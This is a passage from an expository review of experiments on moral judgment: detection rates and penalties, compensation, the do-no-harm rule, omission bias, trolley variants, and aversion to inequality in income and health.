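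Baron and Ritov attribute part of the result to an "isolation effect", in which people focus on the immediate matter and give little thought to secondary effects. When they consider only one offender, they can easily overlook the penalty's effect on other potential offenders. By contrast, someone who firmly believes in just deserts should choose the same penalty in both cases, however the experimenter arranges them. Some participants thought it unfair to consider detection, but more thought it relevant because of the need to deter.

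Showing people two cases that differ in only one way may also hint that the difference should matter, so the comparison could overstate how many people would think of the idea themselves. Even so, only a minority used it. The Chicago students had the reasoning explained to them and still rejected it. Many people probably overlook the chance of detection, and many of those who notice it probably do not want it to affect the penalty.

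Asking about policies instead of individuals had inconsistent effects in these experiments, although Carlsmith and colleagues had suggested that people think about deterrence only when they consider crime in general. Identifying the perpetrator also had inconsistent effects.

### Fines that cannot improve anything

Utilitarians can reasonably argue about detection rates, but they would not support a fine that does no good. In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law*, Baron and Ritov asked whether people would stop fining a company when the fine no longer served a purpose. The 93 people who answered their questionnaire included environmental activists, economists, students and a group of arbitrators, most of them retired judges.

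In ordinary lawsuits, a defendant usually pays the victim, so a large award may reflect a wish to deter the defendant, to help the victim, or both. Baron and Ritov separated these aims with a hypothetical law under which one panel decides how much the company pays the government and another decides how much the government pays the victim. Neither panel knows what the other has decided. In one case, a well-tested contraceptive pill had made a woman sterile. In the other, a vaccine had killed a child, although the disease it prevents was far more likely to kill a child.

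Baron and Ritov then changed one feature of each case at a time. The percentages below generally count anyone whose answer changed in at least one of the two cases.

| Change to the case | Lower amount | Higher amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | | |
| Company would abandon the product altogether, not make a safer one | 31% | 4% |
| Fine is secret and can affect no future decision | 24% | 10% |
| **Compensation** | | |
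| Nature caused the injury | 58% | 0% |
| Company failed to make a product that would have prevented the injury | 32% | 2% |
| Company broke regulations, but this did not cause the injury | 1% | 13% |
| Company pays the victim directly | 5% | 29% |

The usual utilitarian reason for a fine is that it makes companies more careful. This reason applies if a company that stops making a risky pill will replace it with a safer one. If the company will instead give up making pills, a fine may deprive women of a useful product, and a fine that ended production of the vaccine would presumably lead to deaths. Yet only 31% of the 74 respondents in this comparison reduced the fine in either case. Most of those who did mentioned incentives in their explanations, while only one of the others did. Most of the others seem not to have thought about the harm, rather than to have considered it and decided that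 justice was worth it.

The question described what the company would do if it stopped making the pill, but respondents had to infer that a fine might make it stop. Some who kept the fine may have assumed it was too small to do that.

This ambiguity does not arise with the secret fine. Respondents read that the people who knew about it were about to retire and that a long-term insurance policy at fixed rates would cover the cost, so the payment could not affect what this or any other company produced in future. Only 24% of 72 respondents reduced the fine. But keeping it departs less from maximising welfare than fining a company out of the vaccine business does. A secret fine only moves money from an insurer to the government, so a utilitarian has no reason to impose it but little reason to object. Respondents were also told to consider only the justice of the fine, which may have discouraged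 them from thinking about its effects.

### The same injury from a company or from nature

Compensation has a different purpose for a utilitarian. It works like insurance, moving money to people when it does them more good than before, as when a family must rebuild its house after a fire. The amount should depend on what the victim can do with the money. Baron notes that money may do little for parents who have lost a child, and that few people insure their children's lives. But whatever sum is right for parents whose child died from a vaccine is also right for parents whose child died from flu.

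Of the 69 respondents who compared these situations, 58% gave less when the injury was natural and nobody gave more. Deterring companies from causing injuries could justify this difference in real courts, but not here, because the government paid the compensation and another panel dealt with the company. The compensation panel also had to consider only the injured person's situation, so it could not pay generously for vaccine injuries to reassure other parents. A utilitarian could still argue that victims may suffer more when they have someone to blame, and that a payment might ease their grievance.

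Grievance explains less of the result for direct payment. When the payment was secret and insured, so that it could not make any company more careful, 29% of respondents thought it should be larger than government compensation, although the victim's injury was the same as before. Baron thinks people may want whoever caused an injury to undo it.

Schkade and colleagues report that Baron and two other researchers found a similar preference when they questioned people, including judges and legislators, about hazardous waste. Participants preferred to make companies clean up their own waste, even when it threatened nobody, rather than spend the same amount cleaning up far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed. This preference more clearly reduces welfare, because cleaning up the more dangerous waste would protect more people.

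### From companies to criminals

Much of this evidence concerns civil liability and applies only partly to criminal sentences. The formula suits companies better than most criminals. A company can employ people to compare the cost of a safety cap with the likely damages, and one with profits of $150 million a year can pay a large award, which someone else can then use. A longer prison sentence harms the prisoner and costs the state money, and Robinson and Darley doubt that most potential offenders know how long the sentences are. A utilitarian therefore has more reason to adjust a company's damages for the chance of detection than an embezzler's prison term. By ignoring the odds of detection, the Phoenix jurors departed more clearly from maximising welfare than the Princeton students did, but their awards are weaker evidence of what people want for criminals.

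The civil and criminal cases are closer for minor offences punished by fines. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of detection rose. Drivers convicted of violent or property crimes ran more red lights on average, but responded to a higher fine about as much as other drivers did.

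*When does the chance of getting caught matter?* (Kim, 2026) reports five experiments on crime itself, with mixed results. For property harm, participants recommended harsher punishment when the offender was less likely to be caught, though the increase was smaller than economic models prescribe. This held whether the victim was an identifiable person, society in general or the participant. For bodily harm, the chance of detection had no effect, and participants punished mainly according to the severity of the harm.

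This distinction could explain the Phoenix results, since all three of those cases involved bodily injury. It fits the other evidence less well. The chance of detection made no difference to the Princeton students' sentences for embezzlement, a property crime, and the Chicago students rejected higher penalties for tax evasion, which injures no one. However, the Chicago students were judging an official policy that treated two states differently, while Kim's participants chose punishments themselves. People who will raise the penalty for one well-hidden theft may still object to a rule that punishes offenders more heavily in one place than in another.

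### Paying for the offenders who escape

An offender who pays $1,000 for doing $100 of harm can complain that he is paying for nine other people. A defender of the formula can answer that the offender is paying only for the risk he took, since all ten offenders accepted a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and none of them had to commit the offence. The penalty treats the offenders equally ex ante but unequally ex post, because one pays $1,000 and nine pay nothing. The defence is also weaker if the offenders did not know the odds.

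Any system that misses some offenders treats them unequally, but if one in ten is caught, the formula makes the gap between those caught and those missed ten times as large. A utilitarian should care about this too, because taking $1,000 from one person usually does more harm than taking $100 from each of ten, given declining marginal utility. She may therefore prefer to catch more people and fine them less, if detection is cheap enough. A fine below *H*/*p* may also be sufficient, since people who dislike risk will fear a small chance of a large loss more than a certain loss of the same expected value.

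The tax example involves a further conflict, between equal fines and equal expected payments. Suppose the IRS catches 10% of tax evaders in Utah and 20% in California. If the fines are the same, an evader in Utah can expect to pay half as much as one in California. If Utah's fines are twice as high, the expected payments are equal, but evaders caught in Utah pay double for the same offence. The IRS can equalise both only by equalising detection, which was ruled out in the question.

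Even more students rejected the judge's ruling than rejected the tax policy. Concern about paying for other people's offences cannot explain their objection, because every victim in that situation would obtain compensation. The employer therefore had no undetected offences to pay for, and the formula called for a lower penalty. The students probably thought that such a reckless employer deserved punishment beyond the cost of the injury.

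Polinsky and Shavell show how a utilitarian might take such views into account. They assume that people are less happy when they see a penalty they consider unfair, and they count this as a loss of welfare. In their invented example, an offence does $1,000 of harm, the authorities catch 15% of offenders, and people consider $1,500 the fairest fine. The ordinary formula gives a fine of $6,667, but the best fine is $3,946 once people's feelings count. Offenders then pay $592 on average, so people who would gain between $592 and $1,000 commit the offence, although they do more direct harm than they gain. These people make up about a fifth of all potential offenders. The result depends on how strongly people feel about unfair penalties, and Polinsky and Shavell chose that strength for illustration.

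A retributivist would not be satisfied with this compromise, because she thinks a grossly disproportionate fine is wrong even if nobody minds it, whereas Polinsky and Shavell count fairness only because people care about it. Their approach still prevents some of the formula's strangest results. If the government can choose both the fine and the detection rate, it can save money by catching very few people and fining them enormous amounts. For double parking that does $10 of harm, a fine of $10,000 and a detection rate of 1 in 1,000 give the right expected penalty of $10. If people will not accept a fine above $100, the government has to catch one offender in ten to achieve the same deterrence, which means paying for more parking wardens.

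## Making one group worse off to help another more

When setting compensation for an injury, many people awarded less if nature had caused it than if a company had. People also care about the source of a harm when they would have to cause it themselves. Most taxes, trade agreements and vaccination programmes leave somebody worse off, and a utilitarian accepts this if other people gain more. Many people instead follow a do-no-harm rule, which forbids making some people worse off to give others a larger benefit.

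### Bean growers and wheat growers

Baron asked 24 students to imagine being president of a small island that depended on crop exports. Half the farmers grew beans and half grew wheat, and the two groups were equally needy and deserving. The island's only trading partner had made a final offer. If the president declined it, nothing would change for at least two years.

The students answered yes or no to a series of such offers. At first both groups earned $30,000, and every offer raised the bean growers to $40,000. The wheat growers would end up with $20,000 under the first offer, $21,000 under the next, and so on up to $40,000. Baron then reversed the choice. The bean growers now started at $40,000 and the wheat growers at between $20,000 and $30,000, and every offer would bring both groups to $30,000. The utilitarian in this table values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to the recipient's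 income.

| | Starting from equality | Starting from inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Present incomes (bean / wheat) | $30,000 / $30,000 | $40,000 / $20,000 to $30,000 |
| Incomes after accepting | $40,000 / $20,000 to $40,000 | $30,000 / $30,000 |
| A utilitarian accepts if | wheat growers would get at least $23,000 | wheat growers now get at most $22,000 |
| Most common answer | Accept only if wheat growers lose nothing (10 of 24) | Refuse every offer (11 of 24) |

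Suppose the bean growers have $40,000 and the wheat growers $25,000. A student who gave the most common answers would refuse to move the island from equality to this distribution, and would also refuse to move it from this distribution to equality. Neither a preference for equality nor any other view about which distribution is better explains both answers, but an unwillingness to take money from either group does.

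The offer of $40,000 for bean growers and $30,000 for wheat growers also separates the two motives. It creates a $10,000 gap where there was none, but nobody loses, and the median student accepted it. The median student rejected the previous offer, which would have given bean growers $10,000 more and wheat growers $1,000 less.

When students started from equality, they required an average gain of $9,200 in total income, counting one farmer of each kind, before they would give it up. When they started from inequality, they would sacrifice only about $2,000 to reach equality. Anyone who simply ranked the distributions would give the same amount in both cases.

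Equality did matter a little. Baron repeated the questions with the wheat growers $5,000 richer. The gains and losses stayed the same, but almost no option now made the groups equal. The average gain that students demanded fell to $8,100 and the average sacrifice to $1,000, while the most common answers did not change. Twenty-four students answered these questions, and in each series roughly half of them gave an answer other than the most common one.

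### Do the losers lose more than the winners gain?

Losing $1,000 may hurt more than gaining $1,000 helps. If it hurts more than gaining $10,000 helps, then by utilitarian standards the students were right to refuse. Baron thought this unlikely but did not check until a later version of the experiment, which *Do no harm* (Baron, 1996) summarises. Most participants again refused to cut one group's income by more than a small amount for a much larger gain to the other. Yet they judged that the loss they had refused to impose would affect the losers less than the gain would affect the winners.

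A utilitarian might still worry about the effects of the loss, since farmers plan around the income they expect and may resent a president who cuts it. Some people do seem to take such effects into account when they redistribute money. In *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) had participants redistribute unearned money between two anonymous recipients. Participants removed nearly all the inequality when the recipients did not know their starting amounts, but redistributed 20% less when the recipients did know.

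In an earlier version with the same title, Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko (2015) traced the effect to participants who would themselves gamble to avoid a loss. These participants may have assumed that the recipients felt the same. The researchers also asked people to choose a tax rate for someone who had become rich through luck. People chose a lower rate if this had happened five years ago rather than one.

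These participants may have been maximising welfare, if people do suffer more from losing money they have got used to. The workers in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* never learned who had first received the $6, which may be one reason so many spectators were willing to take money from lottery winners. But redistributing a fifth less is much milder than refusing to take $1,000 from one group when the other would gain $10,000.

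### Losers whom nobody can identify

In *Blind justice* (Baron, 1995), participants considered a change that would lower the cure rate for one group of AIDS patients and raise it by more for another. In one version, nobody could find out which group any patient belonged to. This removed the objection that patients made worse off would resent the change, since none of them could know it had hurt them.

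Suppose the groups are equal in size and half the patients in each currently recover. The change lowers the recovery rate to 45% in one group and raises it to 70% in the other. If patients cannot know which group they are in, the change raises each patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 57.5%. Some participants still refused changes of this kind.

The choice resembles drawing lots for the better cancer test, but people have less reason to refuse it because no one can ever identify the losers. Participants may have doubted this, since someone might later invent a test to show who belongs to which group. If they did not doubt it, their refusal does not seem to protect anyone.

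Sheskin and Baumard describe the finding more strongly, saying that most people refuse to help a larger group in this way. In his own summary of what seems to be the same research, Baron says only that some participants refused, and that the other group would gain more, which doesn't mean it was larger. The experiment is good evidence that people can hold the do-no-harm rule when it benefits nobody, but not that most people do.

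Baron found the same resistance to a vaccine that would greatly reduce deaths in one group and slightly increase them in another of the same size. Again, nobody could know who was in which group. The same participants liked the vaccine better when it affected both groups equally, even though the total number of lives saved was the same.

Some people also object to unequal gains when nobody loses. In another of Baron's experiments, students played the head of a school with 100 boys and 100 girls as a flu epidemic approached. They said how much they would spend on vaccination programmes that prevented different numbers of cases among the boys and the girls. On average, they valued a programme less if it helped one sex more than the other. Their valuations did not measurably depend on how unequal the two sexes' infection rates were before the programme or would be after it, so they seem to have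 cared about sharing the improvement equally rather than ending up with equal rates.

Only 16 of the 43 people whose answers Baron analysed clearly valued unequal programmes less, while four clearly valued them more. He had excluded another 14 people who responded only to the total number of cases prevented, exactly as a utilitarian would. Including them would have weakened the average effect.

### Jobs lost and jobs saved

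In late 1993, around the time Congress voted on the North American Free Trade Agreement, Baron asked students about an invented agreement that would cost 10,000 American jobs but prevent the loss of 11,000 others. In a group of 44 students, 69% were in favour and 31% against. In a group of 53, 60% were in favour and 21% against. Some opponents appealed directly to the harm, including one who wrote, "You still lose 10,000 jobs!"

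Most of these students therefore accepted a small net gain, while most of those on the island had refused a very large one. The likely reason is that thousands of workers will lose their jobs whether or not the government signs the agreement, whereas the island's president can decline the offer and leave everyone where they were. Patients who compete for one tank of oxygen are in a similar position to the workers, and most people save the larger number in that case too.

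The second group of students also considered agreements that would create ten jobs for every one they destroyed. When all the jobs were in the same American state, 11% rejected the agreement, compared with 32% when one state gained the jobs and another lost them. A utilitarian can explain some of this difference, because a worker who loses her job can more easily take a new one if it is nearby. But several students objected to one state gaining at another's expense. "I don't think one should gain from the loss of others," wrote one from the earlier group, who had answered a similar question about Ohio and Pennsylvania.

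### Voting against reforms that do more good than harm

It is often unclear whether people who reject an option agree that it would produce the most welfare. Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, therefore asked people for their own verdict on the consequences. They described six reforms, each of which would force people to do something or take away an option:

- a ban on television advertising by political candidates
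- compulsory vaccination against a contagious flu
- compulsory use of an unpleasant mouthwash by infected students during an epidemic
- car insurance that pays out regardless of fault but removes the right to sue
- an end to lawsuits against obstetricians
- a tax that doubles the price of petrol, to limit global warming

In one experiment, 69 people, mostly students, said whether they would vote for each reform. Those who opposed a reform then picked their reasons from a list. The last three columns exclude opponents who said the reform would do no more good than harm.

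| Reform | Would vote for it | Opponents who seemed to think it beneficial | It makes some group worse off | It takes away a choice | It shares the costs unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | 67% | 14 | 57% | 64% | 57% |
| Vaccination | 42% | 30 | 27% | 90% | 30% |
| Mouthwash | 70% | 11 | 27% | 82% | 36% |
| Car insurance | 58% | 17 | 59% | 71% | 59% |
| Obstetricians | 58% | 13 | 53% | 69% | 46% |
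| Petrol tax | 39% | 20 | 75% | 35% | 85% |

The table probably overstates how often people vote against their own judgment, because someone who left one reason unticked did not necessarily think the law beneficial. In a further experiment, 249 people were asked directly whether a reform would do more good than harm and how they would vote on it. In 10% of cases, they voted against a reform they said would do more good than harm, and in 2% they voted for one they did not think beneficial. This inconsistency is fairly rare, but a few per cent of voters can decide a close vote.

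The reasons people gave for objecting to the reforms fit the do-no-harm rule less well than the island results do. Harm and unfairness were the main complaints about the petrol tax, but for the other five reforms people most often objected to losing a choice. In the larger experiment, 19% of the explanations people gave in their own words about the petrol tax mentioned harm, compared with no more than 8% for any other reform. The two people who classified these explanations also had trouble telling complaints about harm from complaints about unfairness.

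*Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) reports that participants wrote as if the loss of a right, or harm to some group, was enough reason to oppose a beneficial law. None of them gave the reason a utilitarian might give, that taking away one freedom makes it easier to take away the next.

Baron and Jurney also tested for status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs just because it is the present one. Half the people in the larger experiment read that the law had already passed by a narrow margin, and voted on whether to repeal it. Support was 67% in this half and 63% among those voting on a new law, after adjusting for how many thought the law beneficial. People also voted to repeal laws they considered beneficial. Status quo bias therefore explains little of the result.

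### Causing harm and letting it happen

A president who turns down the trade offer leaves the bean growers $10,000 poorer than they could have been. But she harms them only by omission, and people tend to judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts. Psychologists call it omission bias when people prefer a harmful omission to an act that does the same harm or less.

The standard example is an experiment by Ritov and Baron from 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could also kill. Anyone who wants the child to live should accept the vaccine as long as it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below nine in 10,000, and those reluctant to vaccinate would tolerate about five on average, so they would rather leave the child with twice the risk than vaccinate.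 People gave similar answers when they imagined setting policy for large numbers of children. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths from flu.

In another study, a tennis player called John wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He knows that the house salad dressing contains something his opponent is allergic to. In one version John recommends the dressing, and in the other he says nothing when his opponent orders it himself. Ten of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

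Baron reports that the share of people who show the bias ranges from none to over 90%, depending on the case. The highest figure comes from a case where three prisoners die unless someone shoots a fourth. In the vaccine experiment, most of the bias disappeared when participants considered what the people affected would want. Someone who believed firmly that killing is worse than letting die would have less reason to change her mind.

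Acting usually means changing something, so omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias. Baron and Ritov (1994) separated the two in *Reference points and omission bias*. They found that people judge acts more harshly than omissions mainly when the outcome is worse than the alternative would have been, which suggests that people object to doing harm rather than to acting in general. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov acknowledge that other researchers have since found cases where people prefer harmful action to harmful inaction, or prefer whatever is normal.

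### One trolley, several tracks

Sheskin and Baumard tested these distinctions with small changes to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for one track, and John can throw a switch to send it down another. In each of five studies, 100 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each read one of two versions, assigned at random. Some versions appeared in more than one study.

| On the trolley's present track | On the other track | Question | Answered yes |
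|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | One person | Is switching acceptable? | 70%, 72% |
| Five people | One person | Is switching required? | 36%, 36% |
| Five people | Nobody | Is switching required? | 92% |
| One person | One person | Is switching acceptable? | 28%, 22% |
| One painting | One painting | Is switching acceptable? | 60% |
| One person | Five people | Is switching acceptable? | 18% |
| One person | Five people | Is switching required? | 14% |

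Most participants agree with utilitarians that John must save five people when the other track is empty, and that he must not steer towards five people to spare one. Utilitarians think he must also save the five when doing so kills one person, but most participants do not think this is required. Most people would therefore permit John to stand by while four more people die than necessary, but would forbid him to cause the same result by throwing the switch.

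She also disagrees about swapping one life for another, since the outcomes are equally good. But John loses no welfare by leaving the switch alone, and a utilitarian might advise him to leave it alone in case he has misjudged the situation. This answer shows how people think about harm, but it doesn't measure how much welfare they would give up.

Status quo bias could explain this result if people dislike any interference that achieves nothing. Sheskin and Baumard included the paintings to test this. Far more people accepted swapping one painting for another, so a general dislike of pointless interference cannot be the whole explanation. It could still contribute, because the dislike might be stronger when lives are at stake. The share who accepted the painting swap, 60%, was also not significantly different from half.

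The samples were small, with about 50 people per version in each study, so a figure of 36% could easily be ten points too high or too low. But the versions that Sheskin and Baumard repeated gave nearly the same results each time, and the main differences are far larger than ten points. Careless answers are a more serious problem. Hardly any moral theory *requires* John to kill five people to save one, but 14% said he must. Some of them had probably misread the question or assumed it was the familiar version. If a similar share answered carelessly elsewhere, the table overstates how many people accept swapping one life for another.

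### What people mean by "required"

The low figure for "required" may arise partly because people reserve the word for duties that someone would deserve blame for neglecting. A person could think that John ought to divert the trolley and still not blame him for being unable to kill someone. A utilitarian can think this too, because blaming someone is a separate act with its own consequences. In Baron's example, we might think it terrible for a pregnant woman to take cocaine and still not punish her, for fear of driving other women away from treatment.

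The version with an empty track shows that participants were willing to call an action required. But John has no excuse for hesitating when nobody is in the way, so they could have meant either that he should act or that he would deserve blame for doing nothing. Researchers could ask about these separately. Sheskin and Baumard mention an earlier study that asked whether someone who fails to switch should be punished but did not report the answers.

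Haste is a less likely explanation. In research by Royzman and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were more likely to say that maximising welfare is permissible but not required.

The share of people who think saving more lives is obligatory also varies with the case. In Kneer and Hannikainen's study, up to about twice as many people may have thought it obligatory to redirect the oxygen tank. The share may vary between countries too. Baron and Miller asked students in the United States and India about someone who could donate bone marrow to save a life. The Indian students were more likely to call the donation morally required, even when the patient was a stranger on the other side of the world.

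## What the cases share and where they differ

People turn down the larger total benefit for different reasons in different cases. The table compares the eight cases by four features that might have influenced people's choices. "Not tested" means that respondents knew nothing relevant about the feature or researchers did not vary it.

| Case | Past conduct | Equal treatment | Harm to one group | Size of the total benefit |
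|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or more equal incomes | Some influence: many want less equality if effort explains income | Yes, mostly as a minimum income | Not tested | Yes, above the minimum |
| Earnings from work or luck | Strong influence | Yes, when luck decided | Not tested | Very little |
| Cancer tests | Not tested | Strong influence if one test can cover everyone | Not tested | Yes, if neither test can |
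| Severe illness | Not part of England's weights | Priority for the worst off, not equal shares | Some: support falls when people learn who loses | Yes, within limits |
| Ventilators, organs and treatment | Yes, against smokers | Some: many would share out livers | Some: fewer would disconnect a patient | Strong for the number of patients, weaker for their chances |
| Sentencing | Strong influence | Not tested | Not tested | Very little for deterrence, more for incapacitation |
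| Offences that are rarely detected | Strong influence | Unclear: students opposed different penalties in two states | Not tested | Little |
| Making one group worse off | Not tested | A little | Strong influence | Some, mainly when people lose either way |

Conduct, equality and harm are each missing from at least one clear departure. Baron described his bean and wheat growers as equally deserving, so past conduct cannot explain why students refused to help one group at the other's expense. Harm is missing from the choice of the cancer test for everyone, because that choice does not protect anybody from losing something they already have. When the Princeton students gave the embezzler who gambled a longer sentence, they were judging only one man, so there was nobody to treat equally. No single feature in the table covers all of these judgments, though a broader idea of fairness might.

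The total benefit has at least a little influence in every case. Most people seem to treat it as one consideration among several, and in some cases they give it very little weight.

### Conduct, need and harm

Past conduct dominates judgments about punishment partly because any question about sentencing involves an offence, whereas a question about cancer screening can easily leave out how the patients have lived. Conduct also matters a great deal when people divide earnings, though over a third of Norwegians ignored it and split the money equally.

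In health care, people weigh desert against need. In Robson and colleagues' experiment, concern for people with fewer healthy years partly offset the penalty for smoking. Smoking can make a person seem less deserving and also leave her in greater need of help, whereas performing badly at work does not usually increase a worker's need for money.

People refused to do harm in both the income and health cases. Students would not cut farmers' incomes, and some participants would not lower one group's chance of recovering from AIDS. In the punishment case, people harm someone on purpose, and the players in Zurich even spent their own money to make unfair trustees poorer. People may therefore apply the do-no-harm rule only to those who have done nothing to lose its protection, in which case a person's conduct and the harm done to them are not really separate considerations.

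It is harder to compare how much the total benefit influenced people's judgments, because the gains differed so much between cases. Redirecting the oxygen tank saves five times as many patients. Leaving a lottery winner with $6 preserves 50% more money than dividing $4 equally, and the better cancer test prevents only 10% more deaths. People may look like utilitarians in triage partly because the gain is so large. The size of the gain cannot be the whole explanation, since most students in Baron's island case refused to take $1,000 from one group to give the other $10,000.

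### The same people judging income and health

Different people answered the questions in most of these studies, but a few researchers have asked the same people about both income and health.

The economist James Tobin argued in 1970 for "specific egalitarianism", the view that necessities such as health should be distributed more equally than income. Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, tested whether people in Spain shared this view. They interviewed 422 people in and around Madrid and Barcelona and analysed 414 of the interviews. Respondents chose between two outcomes for an imaginary community of 1,000 people. In one, everyone would be seriously ill for two weeks of the coming year. In the other, a random 500 would be ill for longer and the rest would stay well. The longer illness lasted three weeks in the first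 choice, then four, five and six. Another set of questions replaced weeks of illness with weeks of lost household income.

Respondents cared more about inequality in income than in health, whereas Tobin cared more about inequality in health. A majority were averse to income inequality. For health, 44% were averse to inequality, 46% preferred it, and the median respondent was neutral.

A utilitarian might give the same answers as these typical respondents, so people can answer differently in each domain without using a different principle for each. If half the community is ill for four weeks, the total is the same as when everyone is ill for two, so someone who thinks every week of illness is equally bad will be indifferent. But if the value of money is inversely proportional to income, losing four weeks' income is slightly more than twice as bad as losing two. The same utilitarian would therefore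 spread the loss of income and count as averse to inequality.

The choices also show little about how strong the aversion is. Someone who accepts the unequal loss at three weeks but rejects it at four could have an *α* (the usual measure of inequality aversion) anywhere from 0 to about 24. Respondents who still preferred inequality at five weeks did depart from minimising illness, perhaps because they wanted as many people as possible to avoid it altogether.

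Opinions about health also split sharply in Canada. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020), in *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, surveyed the public in Ontario and found that average aversion to inequality was greater for income than for health. But nearly half the participants had very low aversion to health inequality and nearly half had very high aversion, so few were close to the average. People objected most to health inequalities that followed income. A utilitarian can share that concern, since illness may do more harm to people who cannot pay for help.

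### How the question can create the difference

For *Specific Egalitarianism?* (2024), Costa-Font and Cowell surveyed about 2,000 people in England in each of 2016 and 2017. In one method, people chose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing the grandchild's position in it. For example, incomes might range from £20,000 to £100,000 in one society and from £30,000 to £70,000 in the other, which had a lower average. In another method, people rated how far they agreed that reducing inequality was more important than improving the total.

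| Method | Aversion to income inequality | Aversion to health inequality |
|---|---|---|
| One choice for a grandchild | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Choice with a follow-up | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with statements, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

For the grandchild questions, a score of 1 means that someone would give up about 1% of income or health to reduce relative inequality by 1%. The gap between the income and health scores was large when people made only one choice, but it almost disappeared when they were given a follow-up. Costa-Font and Cowell consider the 2017 survey more reliable and lean towards thinking that people are about equally averse to income and health inequality.

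Even this comparison is doubtful, because the income and health questions also differed in the trade-offs they involved. Each respondent saw one of four versions of the initial choice. In two of the income versions, the more equal society had a lower average income, so respondents had to give up some average income to choose equality. None of the health versions required a similar sacrifice. In one, life expectancy ranged from 40 to 80 in the first society and from 60 to 70 in the second. The second was more equal and had a higher average, so a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both choose it.

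The scoring method adds to the problem. When someone accepted an average of £50,000 instead of £60,000 to get a narrower range, her choice showed only that her aversion was above 0.36. Costa-Font and Cowell set an upper limit of 10 and gave her the midpoint, 5.18. The average scores therefore depend heavily on the limit and are poor evidence of how much income or health people would sacrifice.

Abásolo and Tsuchiya's respondents were more averse to income inequality if they had answered the health questions first. The gap between their answers about income and health might therefore have been larger or smaller if everyone had received the questions in the same order. Abásolo and Tsuchiya used both orders so that neither would determine the overall result.

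The alternative that researchers offer can also reverse a result. Keller and Sarin's respondents preferred a shared risk of death to the certain death of exactly one person. In Spain, people minded the shared risk more when the question was about health. Abásolo and Tsuchiya suggest that this is because their study compared each option with a safe one in which everyone had the same loss, while Keller and Sarin compared the two directly. The stakes also differed, since nobody died in the Spanish questions.

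People may answer questions about gains differently from questions about losses. In *Decomposing social risk preferences for health and wealth*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen found that the average person in a large representative sample was averse to inequality in both health and wealth when the outcomes were gains. The Spanish questions were all about losses. If a study of income gains and a study of health losses produce different results, the cause could therefore be the difference between gains and losses rather than between income and health.

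### Who deserves help

People in many countries support public health care but are less willing to pay for the unemployed. Jensen and Petersen (2017), in *The Deservingness Heuristic and the Politics of Health Care*, attribute this to a mental shortcut. People judge a social benefit by whether its recipients deserve it, and they tend to assume that sick people do. Using techniques for studying implicit intuitions, Jensen and Petersen found this bias even before people had consciously thought about the question. This bias produces broad support for health care and overrides other influences on opinion.

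This can be consistent with the penalty for smokers, because Robson and colleagues' participants compared patients with one another, whereas Jensen and Petersen compared the sick with people who need other kinds of help. People can assume that a patient deserves treatment and change their minds when they learn how the patient became ill. The assumption also depends on who is ill. Gollust and Lynch (2011), in *Who deserves health care*, found that Americans' explanations for poor health, such as behaviour, biology or social conditions, differed when the researchers described the affected groups by race, class or gender.

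Whether conduct matters at all can depend on scarcity. In a 1992 experiment summarised in *Providing Public Assistance* (1993), Skitka and Tetlock asked people to allocate a drug for AIDS patients, organs for transplant and housing for the poor, each of which had 16 claimants. The claimants differed in how responsible they were for their situation, how much they needed help and how effective the help would be. Participants could help three claimants when scarcity was high, 13 when it was low, and as many as they liked when there was no scarcity.

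When they could not help everyone, both liberals and conservatives turned down claimants they held responsible. They helped other claimants if the need was urgent and the help was likely to work. When there was enough for all, liberals helped everyone, while conservatives still refused those they held responsible.

The experiment varied effectiveness separately, so a utilitarian could not justify penalising claimants responsible for their own need by saying that help would do them less good. Liberals, like the respondents asked about cancer tests, included everyone when they could and used other criteria only when they had to leave someone out. The criteria differed, though, because the question about cancer tests gave no information about conduct.

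Jasper and Ansted found a related pattern when people narrowed down a list of 16 potential organ recipients. Most liberals chose to cross names off when organs were plentiful and to pick names when they were scarce. Conservatives preferred to pick names even when organs were plentiful. Liberals thus seem to start by including everyone when resources are plentiful.

Skitka and Tetlock next let people remove the scarcity. They had 166 students act as director of a health agency and divide $100 million between programmes, then told all of them that the AIDS drug programme was short of money. The students could vote for a larger budget or decide which patients would go without. Of the students, 58% voted for more money. Those who voted against it scored slightly higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which Skitka and Tetlock used to represent conservatism.

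Holding AIDS patients responsible for their illness explained most of this political difference, and the wish to avoid choosing between patients explained the next largest share. Half the students had read that a larger budget would cost them $2 of their $3 payment, but the political difference was much the same whether or not students expected to pay, so self-interest did not explain it.

Skitka and Tetlock conclude from their three 1993 studies that conservatives withhold help both to punish people who break social norms and to deter others from relying on public assistance. This connects decisions about health care and housing with people's motives for punishing crime. Since a utilitarian can accept deterrence as a reason, not every refusal to help departs from maximising welfare.

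### Accepting harm and caring about everyone

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that some people are more utilitarian than others in general. A person who would sacrifice one life to save five would not necessarily equalise incomes less, treat more patients with the same budget or sentence for deterrence. Studies of utilitarian judgment had relied heavily on dilemmas about killing one person to save several, so Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which the Latin American pandemic survey used.

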